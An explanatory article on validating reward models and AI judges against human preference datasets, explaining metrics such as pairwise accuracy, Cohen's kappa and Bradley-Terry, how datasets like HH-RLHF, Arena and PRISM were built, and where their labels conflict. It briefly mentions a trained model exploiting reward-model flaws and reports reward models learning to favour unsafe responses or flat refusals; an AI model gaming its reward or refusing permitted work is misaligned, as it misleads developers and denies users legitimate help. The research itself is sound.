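# Validating reward models and AI judges when human preference datasets disagree

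## What does it mean to validate an evaluator against preference data?

An evaluator is an automatic measure that scores or ranks an AI system's responses. Developers use evaluators to train language models, choose between candidate responses and compare models, largely because human judgement is slow and costly. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison.

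Developers usually decide whether to trust an evaluator by comparing its judgements with a preference dataset. Each entry in the dataset, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a rater preferred. If the evaluator tends to favour the same responses as the raters, developers generally treat it as a substitute for human judgement.

Preference datasets differ in their prompts, the responses they compare, and the people or models that labelled them. A validation result is therefore specific to one source, meaning a preference dataset together with the procedure and raters that produced its labels.

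### Types of evaluator and their uses

Developers train a reward model on preference data to give each response a score. They commonly build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model, which predicts the next word, with a component that outputs one number (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model without writing better responses.

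Reward models are also used to filter training data and for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate responses or to choose between them, often with a written rubric. In Bloom, Anthropic's pipeline for testing how models behave, a judge model scores each transcript for the presence of a chosen behaviour. Some judges favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluators on legal questions, presents each pair twice with the order swapped and averages the results.

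The boundary between the two types is not sharp. *LegalRewardBench* also covers language models fine-tuned specifically to write judgements, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes using a rubric-guided judge, rather than the usual reward model, to provide the training signal for reinforcement learning. Simpler metrics are also evaluators, such as a program that checks whether an answer avoids the letter "u" when the prompt requires it.

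### A preference pair and pairwise accuracy

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

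An evaluator gets this pair right if it gives GPT-4's answer the higher score. That answer is more accurate, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite, so an evaluator that only counted words would get the pair right too. We can't tell from one pair which of these features the evaluator is rewarding, or even from a thousand pairs if the features always occur together.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the evaluator scores the preferred response higher. In the definition that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, use, a tie earns half a point. With invented scores for four pairs, the calculation looks like this:

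| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The accuracy is 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the evaluator is only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Some benchmarks offer more than two responses, and their accuracy figures are not comparable with pairwise ones. In most of *RewardBench 2*, the evaluator must find the one correct response among four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports both kinds of accuracy and treats the multi-response kind as stricter, since one ranking error fails the whole item. An evaluator with 80% pairwise accuracy would pick the best of four only about 51% of the time if its errors on the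 three comparisons were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula.

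The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should assess a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

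### Cohen's kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than another. Suppose a person reviews 100 responses and marks 20 as harmful. A judge that never marks anything as harmful agrees with the person on 80 of them. A second judge marks 20 as harmful, including 10 that the person marked, and also agrees on 80. The numbers come from Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, where the observers answer "yes" or "no".

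Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters labeled independently, each keeping its own rate of "harmful" and "not harmful" labels. For the judge that marks 20 responses, pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For the judge that never marks anything, pₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and kappa is zero.

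Correcting for chance agreement matters less when observed agreement is very high. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, reports 96.2% agreement between its AI judge and human raters on pass/fail verdicts. The agreement expected by chance is 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If two raters each label 90% of items correctly, whatever the true answer, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items regardless of the mix. But by Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the items are truly positive and about 0.25 when one in twenty is. Verbal scales that call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" or "good" are therefore only a rough guide, as Bland points out, and a kappa from one set of items may not hold for another.

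For preference pairs, kappa is simple to calculate if the order of the two responses is random. Each rater then picks the first response about half the time, so pₑ is about 0.5 and kappa is about 2p − 1. An agreement of 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. If the preferred response always comes first in a file, the human label is constant and kappa is zero however good the evaluator is. The analyst must therefore shuffle the responses before computing kappa.

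Many evaluators give graded scores, and researchers often report a rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and human scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two orderings match, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no monotonic relation) to 1 (identical). *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between human scores and those of an AI judge. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of the human score in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

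Correlation ignores any constant offset, so a judge that marks every response one point too low has a perfect rank correlation with the human scores but never gives the same score as the humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests both correlation and agreement for this kind of reason. Of 54 AI judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and only 27 of those also showed human-level agreement by Cohen's kappa.

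### The three parts of a preference dataset

All of these measures compare an evaluator with labels, and the labels come at the end of a longer process. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y is the label. Someone supplies a prompt, one or more models generate responses, and a rater chooses between them. Two datasets can differ at any of these steps.

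A reward model's accuracy can depend on the prompts used to test it. *DualEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models that relies partly on reward models, compares two reward models with the choices of human voters. The public model predicted the winner in 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs, and a proprietary one fell from 87.5% to 73.9%. The samples are small (120 mathematics pairs and 195 coding pairs), so each figure is uncertain by roughly six to nine points either way. The responses also differed between subjects, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, testing the public model on mathematics alone would have given too favourable a view of it.

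An AI judge's agreement with humans can vary with the items, even within a single task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators, but 0.24 on altered versions of the concepts.

**Responses.** How a dataset's makers generate responses limits what the labels can reveal. Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the paired responses. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will show whether raters like formality.

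PRISM and a later dataset, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values, but they generated the responses differently. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 language models, and these differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they stress environmental concerns or offer practical steps. Validating an evaluator on PRISM therefore tests few of the distinctions found in Community Alignment.

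The labels in a preference dataset may come from crowdworkers, domain experts, users of a chat service, language models or programs. *RewardBench 2* combines several of these. Two language models had to agree before a response counted as factually accurate, and a program checked whether responses followed precise instructions. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the raters chose. Raters can express different preferences about the same feature, in some datasets even opposite ones, and some of their labels are mistakes.

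### Disagreement on the same items and between datasets

When two raters label the same prompts and responses, we can count their disagreements and know that they come from the labelling. For *GDPval*, OpenAI trained an automated grader to compare pieces of professional work and found that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the grader came within five percentage points of the agreement between experts.

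*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, follows a similar design. Six annotators each labelled 30 responses, and an AI judge labelled the same responses. The judge's labels matched the humans' 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the humans' labels matched each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). With only 90 comparisons between humans, the gap is too small to show that the judge is worse than another annotator.

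Disagreement between datasets is harder to establish. Two datasets often share no items, so researchers can't directly count how often their raters disagree. They have to infer it, for example by estimating which features predict the labels in each dataset and comparing the results, or by running the same evaluator on both.

Comparing an evaluator's scores across preference datasets requires assumptions about the prompts, responses and raters. Suppose an evaluator agrees with the raters on 80% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another. The second dataset may have harder prompts, responses closer in quality, more careless raters, or raters who want something different, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Equal scores don't show that the two groups of raters agree either, because an evaluator can score 75% on both datasets while the raters hold opposite views on a feature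 that decides a minority of pairs.

### How far a validation score reaches

A high score against one source of preference data supports the claim that the evaluator tends to choose as those raters did, on similar prompts and with responses produced in the same way. *GDPval*'s 66% comes from expert comparisons of work on 220 professional tasks, so it doesn't directly show how the same grader would judge medical advice or casual conversation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* claims only that automated and human scores move in the same direction and that experts endorsed the rubrics and scores for use in that benchmark.

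A developer who wants to use an evaluator beyond the dataset it was validated on has to show that the new prompts resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, that the new responses differ in ways the dataset could measure, and that the people whose preferences now count would have labelled its pairs much as the original annotators did.

The argument about responses is particularly difficult to make when the evaluator serves as a training target. Training changes the language model, which may then write responses unlike anything in the validation data. Even small changes in wording can matter. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models, which have a dedicated scoring component, with implicit ones, which derive a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a response. They trained both kinds on the same data, from the same starting models. When the researchers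 paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit models usually ranked them less accurately than the ordinary ones did.

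## How were the main preference datasets made, and how does that bias each one?

This table describes eight preference datasets, in rough order of age.

| Dataset and date | Prompts from | Responses from | Labels from | Instruction and scale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Crowdworkers in live chats | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest response or, in red-teaming, the more harmful one | About 169,000 comparisons |
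| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), posts from before 2023 | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | No instruction; net votes plus time of posting | 385,563 pairs |
| Chatbot Arena, since 2023 | Website visitors | Two unnamed models | The same visitors | Vote for the better response, a tie or neither | Grows continuously |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | Existing prompt collections | Many language models | GPT-4 | Score each response; 1 to 10 overall | About 64,000 pairs |
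| HelpSteer, 2023 | Mostly information-seeking requests | A Nvidia model | Paid annotators | Rate five attributes from 0 to 4 | About 37,000 rated responses |
| PRISM, November–December 2023 | Participants | 21 language models | The same participants | No definition of a good response; slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 8,011 conversations |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Existing prompt collections | Several language models | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | State a clear or slight preference | 10,461 pairs |
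| Community Alignment, April–October 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B and the annotators | Llama 3.3 70B | Annotators in five countries | Pick one of four responses by personal preference | 233,319 comparisons |

The datasets from before 2024 contain no responses from current models, and HH-RLHF's responses predate ChatGPT. Several of these datasets are still used. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on SHP and evaluates them with SteamSHP, an existing reward model trained partly on SHP, so Reddit votes shape both the training and the test. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses UltraFeedback, and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues uses PRISM as its running example. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on the strength of preferences, uses MultiPref as a test set.

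### Crowdworkers, experts and volunteers

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic paid US-based crowdworkers to chat with its models and, at each turn, choose which of two responses to continue with. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also rated how strong each preference was, and Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest rating. Close calls are therefore rarer in HH-RLHF than in the original conversations, which should make the dataset easier for an evaluator.

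The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF came from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful responses. Anthropic asked them to choose the more harmful of two responses. The released data apparently reverse that choice, since Stanford recommends this part of the dataset in its SHP documentation to anyone who wants labels that denote less harm. A preferred response is just the one that a worker found less harmful. It may still be harmful or useless, and an evaluator that favours flat refusals could do well on these pairs.

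The workers' choices also steered the conversations towards better responses in helpfulness chats and worse ones in red-teaming chats. Anthropic believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others collect harmlessness data by having users pick the more beneficial response.

A few people's judgements dominate HH-RLHF. About 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of the data when Anthropic decided whom to keep working with, and it chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations rather than the quality of their labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators in all. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26 if the order of the responses was random. The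 workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. We should therefore expect the labels in HH-RLHF to favour signs of reliability, such as a link, even when the content is wrong.

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. The voters are volunteers rather than a random sample, so they are people who like trying out chatbots and care enough about a comparison to vote. Their prompts probably include more programming questions and puzzles than ordinary use does. Voters may also have asked a question because they didn't know the answer, so a confident, well-presented error can win.

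MultiPref's makers paid both crowdworkers and experts to compare pairs of responses. According to *ResponseRank*, each pair has two labels from each group, and 227 people took part. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether expertise changes which response people choose, which they can't do with HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. But it has only 5,323 prompts, so it covers far fewer situations than its roughly 42,000 labels might suggest.

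### Preferences inferred from votes and scores

The preferences in SHP come from Reddit votes. Someone posts a question, other users comment, and readers vote individual comments up or down without being asked to compare two of them. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them. To correct for this, SHP includes a pair only when the higher-scoring comment was posted after the other or at the same moment, according to Stanford's dataset card (2023). One line of the card gives the opposite time order, and *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats it, but the card's reasoning and its description of the data fields both support the order given here.

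This rule removes one bias but introduces another, because the preferred comment is never the earlier one. Any feature typical of late comments will therefore predict the label, even if voters don't care about it. For example, late commenters can correct or build on earlier answers, so an evaluator might gain accuracy on SHP merely by favouring responses that refer to what others have said.

Reddit also shows the current score while people vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford warns that the result might have been different if people had voted independently, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Three forums on engineering, cooking and baking supply 42% of the pairs. *Data Checklist* reports that length predicts the label better in SHP than in the helpfulness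 part of HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 is UltraFeedback's only labeller. For the paired version, GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one (*VPO*, 2024). When many people label a dataset, some of their individual quirks cancel out, but any preference GPT-4 has for a particular tone or structure can recur throughout UltraFeedback, and more labels from GPT-4 would not average it away.

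Turning scores into pairs also hides how close a decision was. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* lists two replies to a greeting among the pairs with the smallest margins. One begins "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" and the other offers to help with any questions. GPT-4 scored both 7.0, so its scores gave no reason for choosing whichever reply was labeled preferred. One of the largest margins is between an answer that invents a species of flying rhinoceros, which scored 2.0, and another answer that scored 9.5. Pairwise accuracy counts an error on either pair equally.

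HelpSteer's human annotators rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer has to combine these ratings to get a single preference. If the developer averages all five, a wordier response can beat an equally correct one because its verbosity score is higher.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check paired versions of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The model scored the dataset's preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They attribute part of the mismatch to GPT-4's scoring in UltraFeedback and to simple averaging in HelpSteer. The result can't show whether the dataset or the reward model is wrong when they disagree, because the reward model also learned from preference data and has its own biases.

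The same researchers had a language model classify the prompts. Requests for information make up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each make up 2–6% of the general datasets they examined. A high score on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer is therefore mainly evidence of how well a reward model or judge evaluates answers to questions. The language model also rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse in quality, often because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear.

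### How the choice of responses limits what labels can show

A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the paired responses differ in that feature. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but a model may almost never write the religious reply.

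*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) put most of its effort into recruiting varied people. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to census data in the UK and the US. They held conversations about anything they liked, about their values, and about controversial subjects. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 without seeing the number. In later turns, the model rated highest in the first turn gave two responses.

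Later responses in a PRISM conversation are more alike than the opening ones, and their ratings are closer together. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings, so PRISM can't test an evaluator on long answers. All participants spoke English, and despite the effort to recruit widely, the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

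Zhang and colleagues tested whether drawing on 21 models is enough to guarantee varied responses. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had picked to reflect different values. Most response sets varied along one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

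People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in a secular and self-expressive region that covered only 41% of the human scores, so adding more models gives little extra variety if they all lean the same way.

**Negatively correlated sampling.** Responses drawn independently don't affect one another. Four independent draws from the models in the study included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average. If every draw were equally likely to produce one, the chance per draw would be about 4% (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15), and a rater would need to read about 23 responses for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

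Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. Zhang and colleagues do this by prompting one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", so the model can take its earlier answers into account when it writes later ones. The share of sets with at least one response reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

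They also tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn preferences. For PRISM's prompts, they prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always prefers a given value, such as tradition. They trained or prompted two Llama models with the resulting labels and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the unmodified models.

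Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After this training on independent draws, the smaller Llama model beat its unmodified version on traditional values in 49% of comparisons. Its win rate was 56% after training on PRISM's original responses and 81% after training on the negatively correlated ones. Across four values, four methods and two models, negatively correlated responses gave a higher win rate than PRISM's originals in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values.

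All three conditions used the same prompts and labelling rule, so the experiment is good evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the outcome. On hand-labelled PRISM pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.8% of the time about secular and traditional values and 78.3% of the time about self-expression and survival.

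Community Alignment uses the same sampling method with human annotators. In the first turn, they chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response, and in later turns all four were negatively correlated. Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so the dataset can't show how raters respond to style differences between models, which PRISM captures. The sampling prompt was written to elicit diverse values, so pairs that differ mainly in accuracy may be rare. The ordinary response came from a separate prompt with an instruction to be brief, so a vote for or against it may partly reflect length. Llama also wrote the pre-set prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, although annotators could raise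 these in their own prompts. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but the annotators had to know some English to take part.

### Metrics of scale, label noise and information content

The biases described so far are inferred from the datasets' documentation, which is often incomplete. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) propose three measurements that need only the preference pairs. They trained reward models of different sizes on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF (which covers helpfulness and harmlessness).

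**Scale** is the gain in accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset when the training set doubles. SafeRLHF had the largest average gain, at 2.4–4.7% depending on the model. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of sample size, so a dataset's content seems to matter more than its size.

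To measure robustness to **label noise**, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models based on Llama 2 7B kept the following share of their best accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 94.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 78.9% |

This robustness makes sense because reversing 30% of labels at random weakens a majority preference without overturning it. If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, A still wins 62% of the time after the reversals (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model with enough data can still learn that A is better, though with less confidence. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased. The probabilities fell fastest for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes. They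 took this as a possible sign that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

The retained percentages are hard to compare across datasets. Random guessing is 50% accurate, so it would "retain" 77% of a clean-label accuracy of 65%, but only 63% of an accuracy of 80%. HH-RLHF's 78.9% could therefore mean that the reward model did little better than guessing. The result also depends on the starting model, since the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, retained 92.7%. Randomly reversing labels doesn't imitate a consistent bias. If GPT-4 always favours a certain style, UltraFeedback's labels can be consistent, easy to learn and robust to noise but still fail to reflect what people want.

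**Information content** is how much the two responses in a pair differ. The researchers converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, as expected when both responses come from closely related models. Training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 often helped the smallest reward model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

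For validation, high similarity between responses is a quick warning that a dataset gives raters little to choose between. Similarity doesn't show which features vary, though, since two responses can differ because one is religious and the other secular, or because one answers the question and the other changes the subject.

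## Where do the datasets reward opposite things, and how is that measured?

When one response refuses a request and the other complies, voters on Chatbot Arena ("Arena") usually choose the one that complies. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers tended to choose the refusal if the request was violent or illegal, so no evaluator can agree with both groups on those requests.

Some researchers look for conflicts between datasets by comparing the features that predict each dataset's labels, which shows what the raters disagree about. Others train a reward model on one dataset and test it on another. This measures how much accuracy the model loses because of all the differences between the two datasets, including differences in prompts and responses.

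### Finding the features that predict a dataset's labels

Movva and colleagues find features automatically, in three steps that they ran separately on each of seven datasets. A researcher could instead list features in advance, such as length and politeness, and test each one, but this would miss any preference that nobody thought to list.

**Finding how the responses differ.** An embedding model converts each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's vector from the other's. Because the individual numbers are not interpretable, the researchers then use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that is trained to convert the difference into a short list of features and reconstruct the original numbers from that list. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A positive value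 means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means response B does. This step doesn't use the labels, so the features describe the dataset's measurable preferences.

GPT-5 reads five response pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the best of five candidate descriptions and drop the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset. Mean fidelity was 0.33, so the descriptions only roughly capture what the autoencoder found.

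**Relating features to labels.** A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the outcome:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression fits α, β and γ. Without the length term, a preference for longer answers could look like a preference for any feature typical of them. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, the average change in a response's predicted chance of being preferred when it has more of the feature and length stays the same.

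To find out how much of the labels these features explain, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They used AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features reached a mean AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward model, but the gap varies a lot between datasets:

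| Dataset | AUC of features | AUC of reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features account for nearly everything the reward model learned from Arena but less than a third of what it learned from HH-RLHF, so a preference's absence from HH-RLHF's features is weak evidence that the crowdworkers lacked it. Part of the shortfall may be because the features describe only the responses. When the researchers let a simpler predictor combine information from prompts and responses, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only some of the gap.

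Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, which allows a further check. An AI judge matched the explanation to at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### Features that gain in one dataset and lose in another

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so an "informal" feature from Reddit isn't the same measurement as an "informal" feature from PRISM. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues selected features that make sense in any dataset. They took 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and had GPT-5-mini mark which response in each pair showed more of each feature. They then repeated the regression, again holding length constant, and left out any dataset in which a feature was too rare.

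Some preferences, such as the one for direct and specific answers, hold across the datasets. Others reverse:

| Feature | Raises the win rate in | Lowers the win rate in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | PRISM, HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

When the datasets reward opposite things, Reddit and Arena tend to be on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Reddit's and Arena's labels come from volunteers on public websites, whereas researchers recruited the raters for the other three. Recruited raters may judge more soberly than volunteers who take part out of their own interest. But the five datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the pattern doesn't establish that recruitment is the cause.

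Many of these effects are small. In the separate analysis of Reddit, giving a witty one-liner instead of advice raises the win rate by three percentage points, and using slang or colloquial language raises it by seven. An evaluator that scored jokes wrongly would therefore lose little accuracy on Reddit as a whole.

In Arena, refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, while the winning responses often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. The two estimates come from separately learned features, so we can compare their directions but not their sizes.

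PRISM's participants marked down responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points), but also those that asserted definite opinions (−8). They rewarded substantive information about abortion (+11). An evaluator that has learned a simple rule, either for or against refusing, will therefore do badly on part of PRISM.

The label "refuses the user's request" is also imprecise. The feature occurs in 16% of Arena pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature must include milder forms of reluctance. Removing every pair with an explicit refusal did not change how much Arena's voters favoured sexual content.

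### What Arena's votes do to a reward model and a leaderboard

Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to rank unsafe responses above safe ones.

They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the original margin of error. The two Arena releases they drew on held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the labels had caused most of the harm to the safety score.

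This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect on the reward model. But the swapped labels reflect the researchers' preferences instead of the voters' choices. Most developers would probably make the same change for toxic requests, but they would be deciding that Arena's voters shouldn't define safety, a judgement they can't derive from the preference data. Even with the swapped labels, the reward model got more than half of the safety items wrong.

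The same votes affect Arena's ranking of language models. Arena rates models on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of about 57%. After the researchers swapped the 1,000 labels and recalculated, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Recent, highly rated models tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often.

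Some developers validate an evaluator by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as Arena. A judge that rewards appropriate refusals could do poorly on this check because of how it scores a small number of toxic conversations.

### Testing principles and traits in plain language

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction and derive the principles from the feedback:

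1. A language model reads a preference pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar proposals.
3. The researchers keep one proposal from each group at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and answers "first response", "second response" or "not relevant". The researchers compare the answers with the labels.
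5. They discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and rank the rest by correct minus incorrect answers. The top few form the constitution.

A good constitution should let an AI judge reproduce labels it wasn't given. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, so that a judge following its usual preferences would mostly be wrong. The judge matched 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one derived from the other half of the data. The method can therefore recover preferences that differ from the language model's, at least when they are simple and consistent.

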